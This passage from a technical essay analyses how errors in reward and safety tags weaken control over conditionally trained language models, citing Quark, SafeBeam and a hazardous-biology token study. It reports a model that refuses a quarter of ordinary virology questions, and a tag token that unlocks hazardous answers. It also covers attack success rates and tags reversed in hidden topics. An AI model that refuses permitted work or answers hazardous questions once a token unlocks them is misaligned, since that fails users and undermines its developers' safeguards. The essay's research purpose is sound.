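| Personal information | 0.036 | 0.058 |
| Python style | 0.41 | 0.71 |

For personal information and Python, the worst prompt found for the tagged model scored higher than the worst one found for the ordinary model. Each score is the maximum from a search that involved a lot of chance, so these differences may mean little. The Python scores also cover both the prompt and the response. The worst Python prompt put ten assignments on one line, which breaks the style rules before the model writes anything.

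The prompts that scored worst for personal information were lists of five made-up email addresses, such as "user2@aol.com". A language model tends to continue a list in the same pattern, with or without a tag. The continuation may reveal nothing about a real person, but the scorer counts anything that looks like an email address.

Running the same search from the same starting prompts on models trained with different flip rates would distinguish between these explanations. If tagging errors in training make a tag easier to override, the scores should rise faster at higher flip rates.

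Models trained with equally accurate tags can differ a lot in how well they resist hostile prompts. In the personal-information task, Korbak and colleagues compared a model that had tags throughout pretraining with one that had them only during later fine-tuning. It took ten rounds of searching for hostile prompts to bring the first model to the score that the fine-tuned model reached after one. The same scorer tagged the text for both, so the difference must come from how much tagged text each model was trained on, or from what the fine-tuned model had learned before the tags appeared.

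## Reward bins and confusion between adjacent bins

Korbak and colleagues had a toxicity score for every sentence but used a threshold to reduce each score to one of two tags. A developer can keep more of the information in the scores by sorting texts into several reward bins, each with its own tag. Tagging errors then vary in size, because a text can be tagged one bin away from its true bin or at the other end of the scale.

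### How Quark works

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, built a fine-tuning method around reward bins. It runs in a loop:

1. The language model writes a continuation for each training prompt.
2. A scorer rates the continuations, and each text enters a pool together with its score.
3. The program sorts the pool by score and cuts it into K bins of equal size.
4. The model trains on texts from all the bins, with a token in front of each text that names its bin. A penalty keeps the model's predictions close to those of the original model.
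5. The model writes new continuations, this time with the best bin's token in the prompt, and the loop returns to step 2.

After training, a user supplies the best bin's token.

In their toxicity experiment, Lu and colleagues trained the large version of GPT-2 on 85,000 prompts, with five bins and 16 rounds of new samples. They scored toxicity with the Perspective API, a classifier that Google runs. They then tested the model on 10,000 harmless prompts, with 25 continuations each. The original model wrote at least one toxic continuation for 52% of the prompts, and the trained model did so for 3.5%.

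### Tags that grade on a curve

Unlike a passage in a fixed corpus, which is tagged once, a text in Quark can change tags in every round even though its score stays the same. This is because Quark always gives the top reward token to the highest-scoring fifth of the current pool, whatever those scores are.

The gap between the best and worst tokens can therefore shrink without any scoring errors. For example, a hypothetical pool of 100,000 texts might be split into five equal bins, with average toxicities of 0.02, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. The model then adds 100,000 new texts, all cleaner than those in the two most toxic bins. The worst fifth of the enlarged pool now consists of the texts from those two bins, so its average toxicity falls from 0.6 to 0.4. On a fixed corpus, such a fall would be a reason to suspect wrong tags.

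Sorting the pool again doesn't correct errors because the stored scores don't change. An overrated text stays in the best bin until enough higher-scoring texts push it out.

### The mixture with five tags

Let P_k be the distribution of texts that truly belong in bin k, and let C_jk be the share of the text under tag j that truly belongs there. An ideal model given tag j then writes from the mixture

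p(x | tag j) = C_j1 × P_1(x) + C_j2 × P_2(x) + … + C_jK × P_K(x)

The table of these shares is called the confusion matrix. With two tags, its rows are (1 − a, a) and (b, 1 − b), and the formula reduces to the two mixture equations for good and bad tags. The formula again assumes that the texts that leave a bin are a fair sample of it.

In a hypothetical case with five bins, adjacent-bin confusion moves 10% of the texts in each inner bin up one bin and 10% down one. Each end bin has only one neighbor, so only 10% of its texts move.

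| Tag | From bin 1 | From bin 2 | From bin 3 | From bin 4 | From bin 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10% | 90% |

The columns add up to 100%, as the rows do, because bins of equal size must gain as many texts through mistagging as they lose. This removes the base-rate problem of a two-tag corpus, where bad text is rare and good texts mistagged as bad can make up a large share of everything tagged bad.

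Now let the true average qualities of the five bins be 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and compare adjacent confusion with errors that send 20% of each bin's texts to any of the other four bins at random:

| Tag | Perfect tags | Adjacent confusion | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 3.75 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Gap between end tags | 4 | 3.8 | 3 |

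Confusion between adjacent bins shrinks the gap by 5%, while random moves shrink it by 25%. This is partly because random moves affect more texts, 20% of the pool compared with 16%. But if they affected only 16%, the gap would still shrink by 20%, to 3.2, so most of the difference comes from how far the texts move.

Random moves shrink every gap by the same factor. Moving a share ε of the texts to one of the other K − 1 bins has the same effect as giving a share εK/(K − 1) of them a tag drawn blindly from all K. Those texts have the pool's overall average, so

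retained share = 1 − εK/(K − 1)

For two bins this is 1 − 2ε, the result for balanced classes, and for very many bins it approaches 1 − ε.

Confusion between adjacent bins shrinks some gaps between tags more than others. The gap between tags 1 and 5 keeps 95% of its size, the gap between tags 1 and 2 keeps 90%, and the gap between tags 2 and 3 doesn't shrink at all. An experimenter can use this pattern to distinguish adjacent confusion from errors that shrink every gap by the same factor.

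Although the inner tags keep their averages, their texts become harder to tell apart. If the true bins never overlap, the total variation distance between tags 2 and 3 falls from 1 to 0.8, and a reader guessing which of the two tags produced a text would be wrong one time in ten. If sarcasm also appears in every text in bin 3 and nowhere else, adjacent confusion makes 80% of the texts under tag 3 sarcastic and 10% of those under tag 2, so the gap between the tags falls from 100 points to 70. Random moves between bins would leave a gap of 75 points. A user who wants something specific to the middle of the scale can lose more from small errors than from large ones, while a user who only wants the best text loses much less.

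### Skewed scores

Toxicity isn't spread evenly. Most text has very little of it, and a small part has a lot. With the five average toxicities from the example pool, the same two confusion patterns give:

| Tag | Perfect tags | Adjacent confusion | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanest | 0.02 | 0.023 | 0.064 |
| Second | 0.05 | 0.052 | 0.086 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.124 |
| Fourth | 0.2 | 0.23 | 0.199 |
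| Most toxic | 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.499 |

The gap between the end tags keeps 93% of its size under adjacent confusion and 75% under random moves, much as before. But most users want the cleanest tag, and its toxicity rises by 15% under adjacent confusion and more than triples, to 0.064, under random moves. Nearly half of that 0.064 comes from the one text in twenty that belongs in the most toxic bin.

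The averages of the inner tags no longer stay exactly the same. The fourth tag's average rises from 0.2 to 0.23 under adjacent confusion, because the more toxic neighboring bin is much further from it in toxicity than the cleaner one.

If a user draws 25 texts under the cleanest tag, the chance of at least one from the most toxic bin is again 72% with random moves, but zero with adjacent confusion. Hostile prompts should also be much less effective with adjacent confusion, since an ideal model given the cleanest tag assigns zero probability to text from the most toxic bin.

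If a developer plans to use only the best tag, a scorer's quality therefore depends much more on the share of the worst texts it puts in the best bin than on the share of all texts it puts in the wrong bin.

### Why more bins mean more confusion

We measure each text's quality by its true rank in the pool, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. With K bins, each bin is 1/K wide. We assume that the scorer's error in estimating a text's rank is equally likely to be positive or negative, is always smaller than the width of a bin, and has average size d.

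A text crosses a bin boundary if its error is toward the boundary and larger than its distance from it. Averaged over all errors, a share d/2 of the pool crosses each boundary upwards and another d/2 crosses it downwards. An inner bin contains 1/K of the pool and loses texts across two boundaries, so it loses a share Kd of its contents, while an end bin loses half that share because it has only one boundary.

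With an average error of 0.04, or four percentile points, and five bins, these shares are 20% and 10%, as in the example of adjacent confusion. With ten bins and the same scorer error, they would be 40% and 20%, because there are more boundaries to cross and each bin is smaller.

The effect on the best tag is smaller than these shares suggest. Without errors, the average rank in the best bin is 1 − 1/(2K), the middle of the bin. Errors swap some of its texts for texts from below the boundary. For errors of a given size e, a share e/2 of the pool crosses in each direction. The texts that cross lie on average e/2 from the boundary, so each swap costs e, and all the swaps together cost e²/2. Averaging over errors and dividing by the bin's share of the pool gives

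average rank under the best tag = 1 − 1/(2K) − Kσ²/2

where σ² is the average squared error.

For the five-bin example, the loss is 0.005. Calculating it from the confusion matrix gives 0.02, because that method treats each swapped text as off by a full bin width. But texts that a slightly inaccurate scorer puts in the wrong bin were already near the edge of their true bin, so they are not a fair sample of it. The mixture formula therefore overestimates the harm from this kind of adjacent confusion, here by a factor of almost four.

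### The trade-off in K

The formula has one term that improves with more bins and one that gets worse. It no longer holds at its optimum, K = 1/σ, because some errors there are larger than a bin. A direct calculation shows that the average rank keeps rising as bins are added, though more slowly than it would with perfect scores. As long as a higher score makes a text more likely to be good, a stricter selection can't make the best tag worse.

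Blunders are different. Suppose that the scorer is perfect except that it gives top marks to 1% of texts regardless of their quality. All of them land in the best bin, where they make up 1% × K of the text. With five bins that is 5%, and with 50 bins it is half. If g is the share of blunders, the average rank is roughly

1 − 1/(2K) − gK/2

and the best number of bins is 1/√g, or 10 when g is 1%.

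The table compares blunders with small errors spread evenly between −0.08 and +0.08, which have an average size of 0.04:

| Bins | Wrong tags, small errors | Best tag's average rank, perfect scores | Small errors | 1% blunders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 0.750 | 0.748 | 0.748 |
| 5 | 16% | 0.900 | 0.895 | 0.884 |
| 10 | 36% | 0.950 | 0.939 | 0.909 |
| 20 | 65% | 0.975 | 0.958 | 0.884 |
| 50 | 86% | 0.990 | 0.973 | 0.748 |

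With 50 bins and small tagging errors, 86% of the tags are wrong, but the best tag still works better than it does with five bins. When the errors are blunders, 50 bins work no better than two.

More bins also leave less text for each tag. A pool of 100,000 texts provides 20,000 per tag with five bins and 2,000 with 50. Texts with neighboring tags also differ less, so telling the tags apart improves the model's predictions less. Both problems occur even if the scorer is perfect.

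In Quark, blunders can multiply. Suppose the overrated texts share a recognizable feature, such as a stock phrase, and an ideal model reproduces the mixture in the best bin exactly. If 1% of the first pool is overrated and all of those texts land in the best of five equal bins, they make up 5% of that bin. The next batch of samples is then 5% overrated. If every batch is as large as the first pool, this raises the pool's share to 3% and the best bin's share to 15%, and after four batches the best bin consists entirely of overrated texts. Random blunders don't spread like this, because the overrated texts share no feature that the model could learn.

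### Bins without real differences

If 80% of a pool is equally harmless, sorting it by score into five equal-sized bins produces four bins that differ in score but not in harmlessness. The texts in those four bins have no true bin, contrary to the assumption so far.

Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, found that this preference can be strong. They asked for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019, a question with several correct answers. One leading reward model scored Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, at −1.3 and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, at −19.3. It scored Jack Sock, who didn't win that year, at −18.8.

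On a benchmark of questions with more than one correct answer, one reward model scored a correct answer clearly above a wrong one in 99.2% of pairs, but gave two equally correct answers nearly the same score in only 42.4% of pairs. Most published tests of reward models measure only whether they score correct answers above wrong ones.

To reduce this confusion, they group texts that the scorer can't reliably tell apart. They run the scorer four times with small random changes, measure how much each score varies, and group texts whose scores probably differ by less than a chosen margin. For this model, the first figure fell to 97.4% and the second rose to 52.5%. The trade-off was larger for another reward model, where the first fell from 97.0% to 82.6% and the second rose from 41.4% to 78.5%.

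They also tried splitting the texts at the median score, as Quark would with two bins. For the first reward model, this separated correct answers from wrong ones in only 67.6% of pairs. A median split puts half the answers on each side even if most are wrong, so the boundary often separates answers of equal quality. Viswanathan and colleagues prove that if the noise is small compared with the gaps between true quality levels, a threshold halfway between two levels separates them perfectly and treats all texts within a level alike. This suggests that the number of real quality levels should determine the number and size of the bins.

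Their theory treats noise as something a model can learn, and one of their experiments confirms this. They trained a reward model on preferences, 80% of which favored correct answers and 20% hedging words such as "possibly". A language model trained on the raw scores filled its answers with hedges and got more answers wrong. Training on the grouped scores limited both problems. These experiments used the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, not as tags. A tagged model is probably most at risk of learning noise when, as in Quark, it keeps generating its own training text under the best tag.

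### What Quark's ablations show

Lu and colleagues varied the number of bins from three to nine. More bins made the output less toxic and the language slightly worse. They attribute the lower toxicity to the higher average reward of a narrower best bin, an effect represented by the 1/(2K) term in the formula.

The experiment provides little evidence about the other half of the trade-off, confusion between bins. Lu and colleagues never measured it, for example by having people or another classifier sort the same texts. The Perspective API both sorted the texts and graded the results, as Detoxify did in the threshold ablation. When people compared outputs on prompts like those used in training, they judged Quark's text less toxic than the original model's in 21% of comparisons and more toxic in 7%. When they compared Quark with a standard reinforcement learning method, they judged each method's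 text less toxic in 12% of comparisons, although the API had rated Quark's as less toxic. The human ratings therefore confirm Quark's advantage over the original model, but some of its apparent advantage over the other method may be specific to the API.

Another ablation measured the toxicity of the text under each token throughout training. At every stage, toxicity fell steadily from the worst token to the best. This is only weak evidence of accurate tagging, because with five bins the averages stay in order until 80% of the texts have been moved at random to other bins. Toxicity also fell over time under every token, as expected when cleaner samples keep entering the pool.

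Lu and colleagues also trained a model on the best bin alone, which amounts to filtering:

| Training | Average highest toxicity in 25 samples | Prompts with a toxic sample | Perplexity | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All bins | 0.194 | 3.5% | 12.7 | 0.79 |
| Best bin only | 0.115 | 1.4% | 21.9 | 0.43 |

(Perplexity measures how surprising another language model finds the text, and lower is better. The last column is the number of different word pairs relative to the length of the text.)

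The model trained only on the best bin was less toxic but much more repetitive. Lu and colleagues suspect it had overfitted to a small set of texts. An ideal model would write the same text under the best token whether or not it also trained on the other bins, so the mixture argument doesn't predict the difference in toxicity. Some influence may have spread from the toxic bins to the best token, as it did between the two pools in the inoculation experiments. The narrow range of text from the model trained only on the best bin could also account for much of the difference.

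In a further run, the model wrote its new samples under randomly chosen tokens instead of the best one, and the average highest toxicity rose from 0.194 to 0.286. The scorer still rated every new text, and each text went into the bin that matched its score, so this run did not test wrong tags. Random tokens changed which texts entered the pool. Fewer of them were very clean, so the best bin had a lower standard.

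### Noise within a bin and across its boundary

Li, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Token-level Feedback for Controllable Text Generation*, deliberately added noise to rewards. Their method rewards each token according to how much it changes a classifier's estimate that the sentence has the desired property, such as positive sentiment. In a step called "first quantize, then noise", the method divides these rewards into bins and then adds random noise to each one, limited so that no reward leaves its bin.

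When noise affected only the bins, GPT-2 continued neutral prompts with the requested sentiment 97.2% of the time for positive text and 98.0% for negative text. When the prompt had the opposite sentiment, the rates were 69.4% and 72.8%.

Control stayed stable even under large noise when there were boundaries between bins, but it depended heavily on the amount of noise when the boundaries were removed and noise could carry a reward into another bin. These results are reported as curves over a range of noise levels for both sentiment and detoxification, with no single accuracy figure for the version without boundaries.

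The result supports the idea that a score's exact value matters less than its bin. Noise that leaves a score in the same bin can't affect a model with reward tokens, because the model receives only the token, which stays the same. When small noise pushes a score across a boundary, it swaps the token for that of an adjacent bin, and as the noise grows, these errors come to resemble random moves between bins.

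This is still only indirect evidence about tags, because Li and colleagues use the rewards as weights in training. A wrong reward makes the model more or less likely to repeat a token, but it doesn't put the text under a different tag, so no mixture forms.

The noise within bins also helped. Without bins or noise, both accuracy and variety declined as training went on, which Li and colleagues attribute to the model learning to get high scores from the classifier. Reward tokens may offer some of the same protection, since they hide small differences in score that a model could otherwise exploit.

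Training with three, five, seven or nine bins reached about the same final accuracy, though it was somewhat slower with three or nine. Quark, by contrast, benefited from more bins. One likely reason is that the number of bins in Quark determines how selective the best token is, while in this method it only determines how far the noise can move a reward.

### Graded tags since 2025

Pretraining on a fixed corpus allows a cleaner comparison of coarse and fine tags because nothing is resampled. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on educational web pages, each with a quality score in front. The scores came from a simple model that predicts a larger language model's ratings. One version rounded the scores to three levels, and another used a scale at least ten times finer.

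Fine scores raised the average on nine benchmarks from 46.7 to 47.3, whereas with three levels the average was 46.6. With fine scores, the model needed 60 billion tokens to reach the performance that ordinary training reached with 100 billion.

No learned scorer is accurate to a tenth of a point, so many of the fine tags must have been wrong by a step or more. They evidently still contained useful information, as the calculation for 50 bins would suggest. But Fan and colleagues tested the models with an empty tag, so the benchmarks measure how well the models learned, not how well a user could steer them.

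This seems to conflict with the finding that coarser rewards work better. I think the results differ because the training methods use the score differently. A model that learns from tags can treat two neighboring tags as nearly the same if the texts under them are nearly the same. Reinforcement learning pushes the model towards whichever text scores higher, even if the difference in score is noise.

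Robotics provides a rare case in which developers of a tag-conditioned model measured their tagger's errors. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *ALIGN*, trained robot arms to stack bowls and hang up keys from human demonstrations that included mistakes and second attempts. A labeling model marked each moment as positive or negative, and the robot then acted under the positive label. They checked the labels against human annotations on separate recordings:

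| Task and labeling method | Correct among positive labels | Good moments labeled positive |
|---|---|---|
| Bowls, score then threshold | 98.1% | 71.1% |
| Bowls, direct label | 97.7% | 79.2% |
| Keys, score then threshold | 91.4% | 85.8% |
| Keys, direct label | 90.7% | 89.1% |

The first column gives the contamination of the good tag. With direct labels, a was 2.3% for the bowls and 9.3% for the keys.

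Wang and colleagues argue that a threshold turns small scoring errors near the boundary into wrong labels, the same mechanism that causes adjacent-bin confusion. Predicting the label directly recovered more of the good moments with almost no added contamination. They also trained a labeling model with three classes, but after they merged its classes into two, it was slightly less accurate than the model trained on two from the start.

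The complete method succeeded in 90.0% of attempts with the bowls, compared with 56.7% for the best earlier method tested, and in 56.7% of attempts with the keys, compared with 33.3%. The gain can't be attributed to better labels alone, because the method also changed how the label enters the network. Success still varied when only that part changed and the labels stayed fixed. A correct tag can therefore have a weak effect because the model makes little use of it.

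In *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (2026), a simple agent learned from actions labeled with their advantage, meaning how much better an action is than the usual one. Requesting a higher or lower advantage made practically no difference to its performance on 20 tasks. The paper attributes this to an "advantage alignment problem" in such agents. If a language model behaves the same whichever reward token it receives, an evaluator can train a second model on exact tags. If that model doesn't respond to its tokens either, scoring noise isn't the main cause.

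## How the errors of real taggers differ from random flips

Real tagging errors depend on the wording of the text, so they are common in some kinds of passage and almost absent from others. For example, a classifier that mislabels one joke about the end of the world will probably mislabel the next one too. As a result, the average tag gap can look acceptable even when the tags don't work at all on the subject a particular user is interested in.

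### Where the errors collect

Many errors lie near the threshold, where a small mistake in the score can change the tag. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, describe noise that flips labels most often when the true class is most uncertain. They consider it a reasonable model of human annotation, since annotators should make more mistakes on harder examples.

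Other errors depend on the text's topic. Maini and colleagues tested several small language models as safety scorers, on a scale from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe), and published some of the failures. One model gave a 4 to an article about a student's robotic sunglasses that opened with a joke about the earth's last days, with self-harm and radiation exposure as the stated reason. Another gave a 3 to a regional rainfall forecast, and a third gave the same score to a page of Christmas worksheets for kindergarten, with "illegal activity" as the stated reason. The Llama models often gave a 4 or 5 to text that both human reviewers and GPT-4o-mini, the reference model, scored 0.

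Quoted and educational text is hard to tag because it shares wording with the material it discusses. A historian may quote a racist slogan to condemn it, but a tagger that scores one sentence at a time will score the slogan separately from the condemnation.

Different taggers also fail on different subjects. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), human annotators judged sentences that pretraining filters and guardrails (classifiers that screen a chat model's inputs and outputs) had also classified. The annotators marked an advertisement for cannabis sweets as an invitation to substance abuse. Two guardrails flagged it as unsafe, but the filters let it through. The same two guardrails also flagged a sentence that all four filters kept, although one annotator thought that removing it would lose "some political points of view". Two examples give no error rates, but they suggest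 that swapping one tagger for another may move the errors to other subjects without removing them.

A dialect can have the same effect as a topic if a classifier mistakes its ordinary words for rudeness. Suppose 100 of 1,000 harmless passages are in a dialect, and the classifier wrongly flags 30% of those and 3% of the rest. The dialect then makes up 7.4% of the harmless text tagged good, down from 10%, and 53% of the harmless text tagged bad. A user who asks for good text gets less of the dialect, although nobody meant the tag to control that.

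### What a model learns from text-dependent errors

Let η(x) be the probability that passage x is truly bad, and T(x) the probability that it gets the bad tag. Menon and colleagues let both error rates vary with the passage, which gives

T(x) = (1 − ρ_bad(x)) × η(x) + ρ_good(x) × (1 − η(x))

With random flips, ρ_bad and ρ_good are constants. Their paper is about classifiers, but Bayes' rule turns T into a statement about a generative model. If q is the share of all passages with the bad tag and p(x) is the frequency of x in the corpus, an ideal model given the bad tag writes x with probability

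p(x | bad tag) = p(x) × T(x) / q

This holds for any tagger. The model writes more of whatever the tagger tends to flag, whether or not it is bad. For a behavior f, the gap works out as

tag gap = Cov(f, T) / (q(1 − q))

where the covariance, Cov, measures how closely f and T rise and fall together. A tagger that reacts to swearing therefore produces a large gap in swearing and a smaller one in contempt.

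The formula for random errors still holds exactly for whether a passage is truly bad, however the errors arose. If f is 1 for truly bad passages and 0 for the rest, its average is 1 − b under the bad tag and a under the good tag, so the gap is 1 − a − b. The errors need to be random only for the formula to cover other behaviors, such as how severe the bad text is.

Here is a hypothetical balanced corpus in which good passages have a toxicity of 0, half the bad ones are mild (0.2) and half are severe (0.8). The tagger mistags 5% of each class:

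| Bad passages under the good tag | Average under the good tag | Average under the bad tag | Tag gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (perfect tags) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A random sample | 0.025 | 0.475 | 0.45 |
| Only mild ones | 0.010 | 0.490 | 0.48 |
| Only severe ones | 0.040 | 0.460 | 0.42 |

Both contaminations are 5% in each row with errors. If the errors lie near the threshold, the missed passages are mild and the formula overestimates the loss of control. It underestimates the loss if the tagger misses severe abuse because the wording is polite, and the good tag then yields four times as much toxicity as it does with mild misses.

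The results of Menon and colleagues require ρ_good(x) + ρ_bad(x) to be below 1 for every passage, so that there is always some signal to learn from. Under this assumption, if good and bad passages with the same wording are equally likely to be mistagged, the most accurate classifier for the noisy tags is also the most accurate for the clean ones. The paper's basic guarantee contains the factor 1/(1 − 2ρ_max), where ρ_max is the highest flip rate for any passage. This factor is 1.1 if the highest rate is 5%, and 10 if some passages reach 45%, even if the average is 5%. If the two rates add up to 1 in some topic, the tags there carry no information, and if they add up to more, the tags are reversed.

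### Three corpora with the same average gap

Suppose that a corpus covers many topics of equal size, that half the passages in each topic are bad, and that the average flip rate is 5%. Within a topic, the gap in the share of bad passages is 1 minus twice that topic's flip rate. Because this is a straight line, the average gap depends only on the average flip rate, and three very different corpora come out alike:

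| Tagging errors | Gap in most topics | Gap in the affected topics | Average gap | Information kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% flips in every topic | 0.9 | – | 0.9 | 71% |
| Random tags in a tenth of topics | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 90% |
| Reversed tags in a twentieth of topics | 1 | −1 | 0.9 | 100% |

When tagging errors are spread evenly across topics, every user who chooses the good tag gets bad text one time in twenty. When the tags are instead reversed in a twentieth of the topics, most users who choose the good tag never see bad text, but those who ask about an affected topic get it every time, and would get good text by choosing the bad tag.

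Such a reversal could happen in a forum for victims of harassment. A tagger that detects threatening words would flag the victims, who quote the threats, and miss the harassers, who write politely.

The last column shows the mutual information between tag and text as a share of its value with perfect tags, assuming that a reader can always recognize both the class and the topic. The reversed tags keep all of it because they are perfectly predictable from the text. Attending to them lowers the training loss as much as attending to correct tags would, so the loss doesn't reveal the errors. Random flips, by contrast, limit how much the tags can lower the loss.

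An evaluator could miss the problem too. If 5% of topics are reversed and an evaluator tests 20 topics chosen at random, there is a 36% chance that none of them is reversed. The evaluator would need to test 59 topics to get that chance below 5%.

A tagger may also flag an entire topic, such as sexual health, as bad. The good tag then hardly ever appears with that topic in training, so an ideal model given the good tag avoids the topic. If the user's prompt raises it anyway, the model has hardly any examples of how to continue under the good tag. An evaluator who counts only bad outputs would miss this problem, because a model that avoids the topic produces no bad outputs about it.

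### A harmfulness tag inside the text

Maini and colleagues tagged web text using two scorers. They first had GPT-4o-mini score a sample of web pages from 0 to 5 and give a short reason for each score. Mild profanity or a passing reference to alcohol is enough for a 1, and detailed advice that could lead to harm gets a 4. One scorer was the language model Qwen 2.5-7B, which received the same instructions as GPT-4o-mini. The other was a much smaller text-embedding model, which they fine-tuned on scored examples that included 4chan posts and comments from public toxicity datasets. Each passage got the higher of the two scores.

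Taking the higher score reduces misses and adds false alarms. Suppose that 10% of passages are unsafe and that each scorer misses 20% of them, wrongly flags 5% of safe passages, and errs independently of the other. These numbers are hypothetical:

| | One scorer | Higher of two scores |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe share of untagged text (a) | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| Safe share of tagged text (b) | 36% | 48% |
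| Retained share | 62% | 52% |

The untagged text becomes much cleaner, and the gap between the settings shrinks. Real scorers often fail on the same passages, so the improvement in a would be smaller.

Maini and colleagues measured the scorers' accuracy against held-out GPT-4o-mini scores. They cared most about recall, the share of unsafe text that a scorer catches, because they wanted to keep harmful text out of their safe training sets. Combining the two scorers gave a stronger filter, but the combined filter overestimated the danger of many passages that GPT-4o-mini had scored 0. Two existing tools, Llama Guard and a profanity checker, did far worse. These results all measure agreement with GPT-4o-mini, so they don't reveal any mistakes it shares with the scorers.

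The tag, a token meaning "potentially unsafe content", appears at random positions within each unsafe text rather than in front of it, as in most conditional training. These tokens amount to 5% of the text's length, and safe text contains none. The model learns to predict the tag along with the words. During generation, the paper's search procedure, SafeBeam, keeps several candidate continuations at once. At each step it checks how probable the tag is as the next token of each candidate, discards the half where the tag is most probable, and keeps the most likely of the remaining candidates.

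SafeBeam uses the model as a classifier, so tagging errors affect it differently. With random flips, T(x) rises steadily with η(x), so an ideal model still ranks the more harmful candidate higher. SafeBeam discards candidates by rank, so moderate random noise should do it little harm. Errors that depend on the text change the ranking. If the tagger flagged friendly swearing and passed polite contempt, SafeBeam would discard the swearing and keep the contempt.

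Misses cause a further problem, because untagged text is evidence that no tag is coming. If the tagger missed 5% of unsafe passages in a corpus, an ideal model starts a clearly harmful text with a probability of about 4.8% that the next token is a tag. After 100 tokens without a tag, the text is probably one of the missed passages, and the model's probability falls to about 0.5%. It falls by similar amounts for candidates of the same length, so their ranking may stay the same, but the differences between them become small and easy for a real model to get wrong.

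### How often to tag, and when to start

Maini and colleagues tested tags at 3%, 5% and 10% of positions, and attacks succeeded least often at 5%. After harmless fine-tuning on arithmetic, attacks succeeded 20.0% of the time against a model trained on rephrased web text, examples of refusals and moral lessons, but no tags. Adding the tags and SafeBeam reduced this to about 8%. When they introduced the tags only in instruction tuning, after ordinary pretraining, attacks succeeded about 30% of the time. These experiments varied the amount and timing of tagging but not the scorers, so they don't measure the effect of wrong tags.

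Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) later tested the effect of timing in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and introduced the tags, along with the rephrased text and refusals, at the start, after 20% of training or after 60%. Until then, the models saw only safe text. A fourth model saw only safe text throughout.

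With SafeBeam, starting at the beginning gave the safest models, both right after pretraining and after fine-tuning. It also gave the clearest internal separation of safe and unsafe text, as measured by a simple classifier trained on the model's activations. With ordinary sampling, where the tag plays no part in choosing words, starting after 20% or 60% was usually safer. These later starts also made SafeBeam work better against attacks that optimize a string of characters to break the model.

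The same scorers supplied the tags in every run, so tagging accuracy cannot explain the differences in how well SafeBeam worked. Sam and colleagues suggest that training with tags from an earlier point gives the model more time to strengthen the association between the tag and harmful text. The models that started earlier also saw more tagged text, and the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of timing from the effect of quantity. An evaluator who finds that a tag has little effect should therefore check how long the model trained with it before concluding that the tags were wrong.

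### Hazardous biology, tagged by vocabulary

Lee and colleagues built their biology scorer from two keyword lists, one of laboratory terms such as "plasmid", "CRISPR" and "synthesis", and one of clinical terms such as "patient", "symptom" and "cohort". They took 1,000 sentences that matched each list, converted them to vectors with a general-purpose text encoder, and subtracted one list's average vector from the other's to get the direction that defines the hazard score.

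The score measures how much a sentence sounds like laboratory work. In one marked document, a review of immune disorders linked to the Epstein-Barr virus, the hazard token precedes 7 of the 18 sentences. One of the seven only lists the immune cells that keep the infection under control. A dangerous instruction written in clinical language could go unmarked because it doesn't sound like laboratory work. The paper acknowledges that the score depends on wording and could be more accurate.

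In spite of this, the token had a strong effect. They measured their 14-billion-parameter Qwen model both with and without it:

| Questions | Correct with token | Correct without | Refused without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 80.4% | 10.1% | 86.3% |
| Virology | 53.6% | 45.2% | 25.3% |
| General biology | 84.9% | 66.4% | 20.4% |
| Subjects outside science | 89.1% | 89.2% | 0.1% |

The gap is 70 points for hazardous biology and practically zero outside science. Between these extremes, the model refuses a quarter of ordinary virology questions, a local error that a single average would hide. The token unlocks answers when it appears at the start of the model's reply, as it did in training. When a user typed it into the question instead, refusals of hazardous questions rose slightly, to 88.8%.

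The tags in the training documents explain only part of this gap, because the fine-tuning also taught the model when to answer and when to refuse. When Lee and colleagues left the documents untagged but kept the fine-tuning, the model answered 36.9% of hazardous questions correctly without the token, compared with 17.9% for the full method in the same test format. Its virology score was slightly higher, at 50.4% against 48.2%. Tagging the documents therefore mainly made the refusals more reliable.

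They also moved the threshold and scored each model on both how much hazardous knowledge it withheld and how much virology it still answered. The score was 0.701 with no sentences marked and peaked at 0.831 with 40.5% marked. It was lower at 25%, because the model gave more hazardous answers, and at 86%, because it answered fewer virology questions. With open-ended questions instead of multiple choice, the best share to mark was about 64.5%. In both formats, the best threshold nearly matched the hazard level of the questions used for fine-tuning. There seems to be no single correct boundary for such a tag, so counting its errors requires first deciding what it should mark.

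In another experiment, they randomly varied the share of correct answers after the token from 30% to 100%. Models that kept more hazardous knowledge were better at refusing only the hazardous questions (a rank correlation of 0.54). This didn't test wrong tags, because the wrong answers were still answers to hazardous questions, so every token was in the right place.

### Tags that record a source

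A web address almost always identifies a page's source correctly, but it predicts behavior only roughly. Suppose 15% of posts on a forum and 0.1% of passages in an encyclopedia are rude. If a developer uses the two addresses as the bad and good tags for rudeness, b is 85%, a is 0.1%, and the gap is only 15% of what perfect tags would give. The good setting still works well. If 3% of the whole corpus is rude, the encyclopedia's address reduces rudeness by a factor of 30. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that starting a prompt with Wikipedia's address cut toxic output several-fold.

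Like CTRL's horror code, the address is also associated with everything else that distinguishes the source, including its subjects and tone. A user who only wants a polite email may find that Wikipedia's address makes the email read like an encyclopedia entry.

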